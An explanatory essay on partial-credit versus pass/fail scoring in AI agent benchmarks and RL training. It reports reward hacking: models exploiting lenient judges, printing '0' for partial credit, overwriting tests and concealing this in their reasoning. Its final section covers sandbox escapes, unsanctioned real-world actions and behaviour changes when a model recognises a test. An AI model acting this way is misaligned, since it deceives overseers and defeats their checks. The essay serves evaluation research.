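In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, a participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The participant suggests instead making each further gain count for less, so that an agent prefers a safe, moderate result to a gamble on a huge one. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the best, a simple approximation of a quantilizer that needs no special training. No action becomes more than N times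 as likely as it was under the base distribution, but the developer still needs a base distribution that is safe.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead use the possibility of a large loss to deter the agent from risky schemes. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward of −L, a large loss, is also possible. Suppose it usually gets 0.95, L is 999, and a new scheme could earn it 1. The agent rejects the scheme if it estimates the chance of the large loss at more than 1 in 20,000, because it can gain only 0.05. When its expected reward falls below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

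Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance approaches at least that of its best mentor. They also prove that the agent, when acting on its own, won't be the first to cause any event with a sufficiently simple description. Both results depend on the mentors. Once a mentor has caused such an event, the second result no longer rules it out, and an agent that has been getting low rewards risks less by trying something new.

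## What do experiments with AI agents show about graded and pass/fail scoring?

An AI agent that scores 80% on a set of tasks may have done 80% of the work on each task, or finished 80% of the tasks and failed the others completely. Partial credit measures how much of a task the agent completes in one attempt. The full-success rate is the share of attempts in which it completes the whole task, so it corresponds to a goal's satisfaction rate. Training on a pass/fail reward amounts to training for a higher full-success rate.

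### A rubric tree for replicating research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning research. The agent gets one of 20 papers from a 2024 conference and has to write code that reproduces the paper's results without looking at the original code.

Each paper has a tree-shaped rubric, which the researchers wrote with one of the paper's authors. The root is a broad outcome, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. The items below it become more specific, down to leaves that an expert could each check in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. A judge marks each leaf 1 or 0, and each parent gets the weighted average of its children's scores.

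Some leaves check whether the code looks correct, some whether it runs, and some whether its results match the paper. If one result has a leaf of each kind, with weights of 2, 1 and 2, code that looks correct but crashes scores 2/5 = 40%, although it reproduces nothing. Starace and colleagues note that matching results would be enough to define a replication, but they added the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

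The tree resembles a goal model. Starace and colleagues require that fulfilling all the children of an item fulfils the item itself, which is also the condition for a complete AND-refinement. But in a goal model, a parent that needs all its subgoals fails if one of them fails, while a PaperBench item keeps part of its score if one of its children fails. The rubric also has no obstacles, so a failed leaf doesn't show why the agent failed or how likely it is to fail again. The rubric doesn't set a required rate either, such as the share of papers that an agent should replicate in full.

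The best agent in early 2025, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average score of 21.0%. It may have reached that average without replicating any of the papers. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these scores don't show how well current agents would do.

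Marking an attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use an AI model as the judge. Their best judge had an F1 score of 0.83 when compared with human markers, where 1 would mean no wrong passes and no missed ones. The researchers set a run's score to 0, whatever its average, if the agent used material from forbidden websites, which happened in 10 of 646 runs.

### Four scores for the same attempt

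*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. The first version scored each task pass/fail, so an agent that missed only a final check got the same 0 as one that made no progress. Tasks in the new version average 27.25 checkpoints, which are scored from the final state of the computer, so agents can complete them in any order.

The score depends on how the benchmark combines its checkpoints. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) defines four measures for web agents. Suppose a task has two checkpoints, and an agent gets both steps of one right and 6 of the 8 steps of the other:

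| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | not every step is right | 0 |
| Share of checkpoints completed | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Average share of each checkpoint | (1 + 0.75) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Share of all steps | 8 of 10 | 0.8 |

*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average partial credit. Comparing the two shows whether an agent that rarely finishes a task tends to fail early or nearly succeed.

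*VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants over long periods, gives safety checks the largest weights so that an agent can't make up for an unsafe action with routine work. This works only if the weight is large enough. Suppose one safety check carries a share w of the total weight. An agent that fails it but passes every other check scores 1 − w, while a safe agent that earns half of the remaining weight scores w + (1 − w)/2. The safe agent scores higher only if w is more than a third.

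### Success on every attempt

A customer-service agent should handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. Each attempt is still pass/fail. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

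and the benchmark averages this over all tasks. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, for example, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 15/28 = 54% and pass^8 is 0. An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on τ-bench's retail tasks 61% of the time in a single attempt and 25% of the time in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the agent would succeed in all eight about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). It must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

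*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives newer results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each:

| Model | At least one of 20 attempts succeeds | All 20 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate for all 20 attempts, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra had 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%.

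The figures in the last column are somewhat too high. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts at 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but the table lists 11.8%. The benchmark uses a plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the power of 20. A task with 19 successes therefore counts as 0.95²⁰ = 36%, whereas the τ-bench formula would count it as 0.

Agents with the same satisfaction rate can also differ widely in pass^k. Suppose one agent fails at random on 5% of attempts, and another always fails on the same 5% of tasks and never on the rest. Both have a satisfaction rate of 95%, but pass^20 is 36% for the first and 95% for the second. Predictable failures are easier to manage if a firm can hand those tasks to its staff. Otherwise the agent fails the same customers every time, like callers in a district that ambulances never reach on time.

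Some failures are very consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in data analysis, with three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of 0, and the best agent reached only 11%.

### Does partial credit help an agent learn?

Most of the training experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward r with the average for the group:

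advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails under a pass/fail reward, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Partial credit can distinguish better failures from worse ones.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extended this kind of training to tasks without an answer key by having a judge check each answer against a list of weighted criteria. A pass/fail reward is the special case of a single criterion with a weight of 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model's average score on seven benchmarks of writing, dialogue, medicine and science rose from 39.2 to 45.6. But imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 45.0, so the rubric reward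 added little over this simpler method.

That experiment has no pass/fail reward for comparison. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) has one, for agents that work over several turns. The untrained model scored 0.522 on average. Training with partial credit raised this to 0.563 over five runs, while pass/fail training lowered it to 0.484. Partial credit also led by 5.2 percentage points on the benchmark's official success rate. A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) did almost as well as the finer one, at 0.560. Partial credit helped because it created some difference in scores within groups where every attempt would otherwise have scored 0.

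Results for programming are less favourable to partial credit. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a program either for passing all its tests or for the share of tests it passed, and kept everything else the same. They measured full success on 403 new problems. RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

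| Model and algorithm | One attempt, pass/fail reward | One attempt, partial credit | Best of 16, pass/fail reward | Best of 16, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

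The differences are small, since 2 percentage points is about eight problems, but the pass/fail reward gave better results in all four comparisons for the best of 16 attempts. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage then disappeared. Switching from partial credit to pass/fail rewards after the first third of training gave about the same result as using pass/fail rewards throughout.

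In groups where the rewards differed at all, Li and colleagues found that 47% of programs got a score between 0 and 1. The two rewards were therefore not nearly identical, as they would have been if programs tended to pass all their tests or none. The more likely explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, a slow brute-force program might pass 8 of 10 tests because only two use large inputs, while a much better program with one wrong line fails all ten. Partial credit then gives a higher score to the program that is harder to fix.

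These results are compatible with those for multi-turn agents. Partial credit helps most when the agent almost never succeeds completely and the intermediate steps lead towards success. Pass/fail rewards give the agent enough to learn from when some attempts succeed. Developers can also use both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining pass/fail rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

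### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A rubric score can rise because answers improve or because the judge makes more mistakes in the model's favour. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by having three stronger AI models re-mark the answers. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated

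exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three stronger judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two different judges:

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

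With the weaker judge, most of the credit the model was gaining by the end was undeserved. The measured rates of undeserved credit are probably too low, because a credit counts as undeserved only if all three stronger judges reject it. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

In the largest group of errors, 33%, the judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a criterion requiring two things. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another error, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or general safety advice when the required content is missing.

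A more accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the stronger judge was used for training, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces part of the problem to the weighted sum. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for appropriateness, based on criteria that doctors wrote and that weren't used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. Both scores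 come from an AI judge, so the study doesn't show what clinicians would think of the answers.

The weighted sum explains the fall better than length alone does, since cutting answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. Under a weighted sum, a correct decision about urgency may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to add. The same flaw raised the score of the refund agent that did everything except pay the right customer.

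The researchers then grouped the criteria so that each group counted only if the answer met all of them. If the criteria hold independently, an improvement in one of them is worth

(group's share of the total weight) × (chance that all the others in the group hold)

When three equal criteria form a group with 30% of the total weight, the group adds 0.3 to the reward only if all three hold. If each of the other two holds independently half the time, making the third hold every time instead of never adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 to the expected reward. If the other two always hold, it adds 0.3. Under a weighted sum, it would add 0.1 in both cases. Grouping therefore favours finishing one group over meeting the easy criteria in several.

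This treats each group as an AND-refinement, and it recovered a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria. ProRubric, the full method, also rewrites each group and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on detailed criteria to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

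The researchers also edited answers from the untrained model to see what each reward would encourage. The numbers are changes in the reward:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Deleting the key advice lowers the weighted-sum reward by 0.9, which is negligible because rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the rewards by about 1 point. Grouping the criteria doesn't solve this, because the deletion then lowers the reward by only 0.8.

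ProRubric may also have a weakness, given Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Its judge gives one verdict on a whole group of requirements, and this is the type of criterion that judges most often pass when only part of it holds. It may be safer to have the judge mark each requirement separately and have a program check that every mark is 1.

Partial credit can be gamed without any judge at all. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 1 for passing all its tests and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B learned to write programs that ignored the problem and just printed something like "0". Suppose a serious attempt passes with probability p and crashes with probability e. Its expected reward is

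p + 0.2 × (1 − p − e)

A program that just prints "0" almost always gets the partial credit of 0.2. A serious attempt scores higher on average only if its chance of passing is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. For example, an attempt that passes 5% of the time and crashes 30% of the time scores 0.18 on average, which is less than printing "0" would get. The models trained with the partial credit completed fewer programs than one trained without it.

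### Cheating on pass/fail tests

A pass/fail reward removes these easy points, but agents can still pass a test without doing the work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes coding agents that submit code designed to trick the tests, and either omit this from their written reasoning or present it as legitimate. As this cheating becomes more common, the full-success rate rises too.

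One way to measure such cheating is to set tasks that a program can pass only by cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) uses tasks in which one test has an altered expected result or two tests contradict each other. If the instructions require a program to return 4 and the test checks for 5, any program that passes must have cheated. The pass rate on these tasks therefore measures cheating without relying on a judge's opinion.

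The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that pass/fail rewards are harder to game than partial credit because they give a model fewer things to exploit. The *Agnostics* experiment supports this. The survey also describes a study in which basing the reward for a chain of steps on its weakest step rather than on the sum of all steps substantially reduced gaming.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares pass/fail and graded rewards. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its program. The pass/fail reward required the program to pass every test, while the graded reward gave credit for the share of tests passed. With the graded reward, the model started cheating regularly slightly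 later, but the delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the difference in cheating was negligible.

This result makes sense for that loophole, because a model that controls the test can get full marks under either reward. It doesn't contradict *Agnostics*, where the partial credit itself created the loophole. Wong and colleagues' pass/fail reward wasn't entirely pass/fail, since the model also got a small reward for code that compiled. In two of their runs with partial credit, the model's answers became extremely long and useless, which the researchers did not see with the pass/fail reward.

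So neither graded nor pass/fail scoring is safer in every case. A weighted sum adds ways to gain reward without finishing the task, and requiring all the parts removes many of them. But the choice of scoring makes little difference if an agent can tamper with the test.

### Published rates of unwanted conduct

Developers of AI models also publish full-success rates for tests of whether a model avoids unwanted conduct. These rates appear in system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model before releasing it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that in controlled tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

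Such tests can supply the main parts of a probabilistic goal: a defined set of cases, a rule for deciding whether each case is a failure, and a measured rate. For example, if a model escaped the sandbox in 3% of scenarios, its satisfaction rate for the goal of staying inside would be 97%.

A comparison with earlier models can show an improvement, but judging whether 3% is acceptable takes a required rate. Anthropic expresses its overall judgements in words rather than numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and the claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) use terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". A strict numerical limit would also require many tests. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent scenarios with no failures.

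A failure rate from a test also can't be applied directly to everyday use, because testers design the scenarios to tempt the model. In obstacle-model terms, the test measures the chance of failure once the obstacle has occurred, not how often the obstacle occurs. If one session in 10,000 had a sandbox as weak as the ones in the test, a model with a 3% failure rate would break out in 3 sessions per million.

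A test rate can also come from conditions that ordinary users never encounter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, which turned off the model's cybersecurity safeguards and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but because there were so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 11% to 35%.

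Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the system card for Mythos 5.2 measures this. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, based on signs inside the model that it treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness affected something the model did. The card reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. This method converts each transcript's graded score into a pass/fail result, then reports the results as a rate.

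As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. The effect could be large. If a model classifies 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never breaks out in those, an overall rate of 3% means that it breaks out in 3%/0.57 = 5.3% of the others. If it is instead less careful in scenarios it classifies as tests, because nothing is at stake in them, the rate in real situations would be below 3%.
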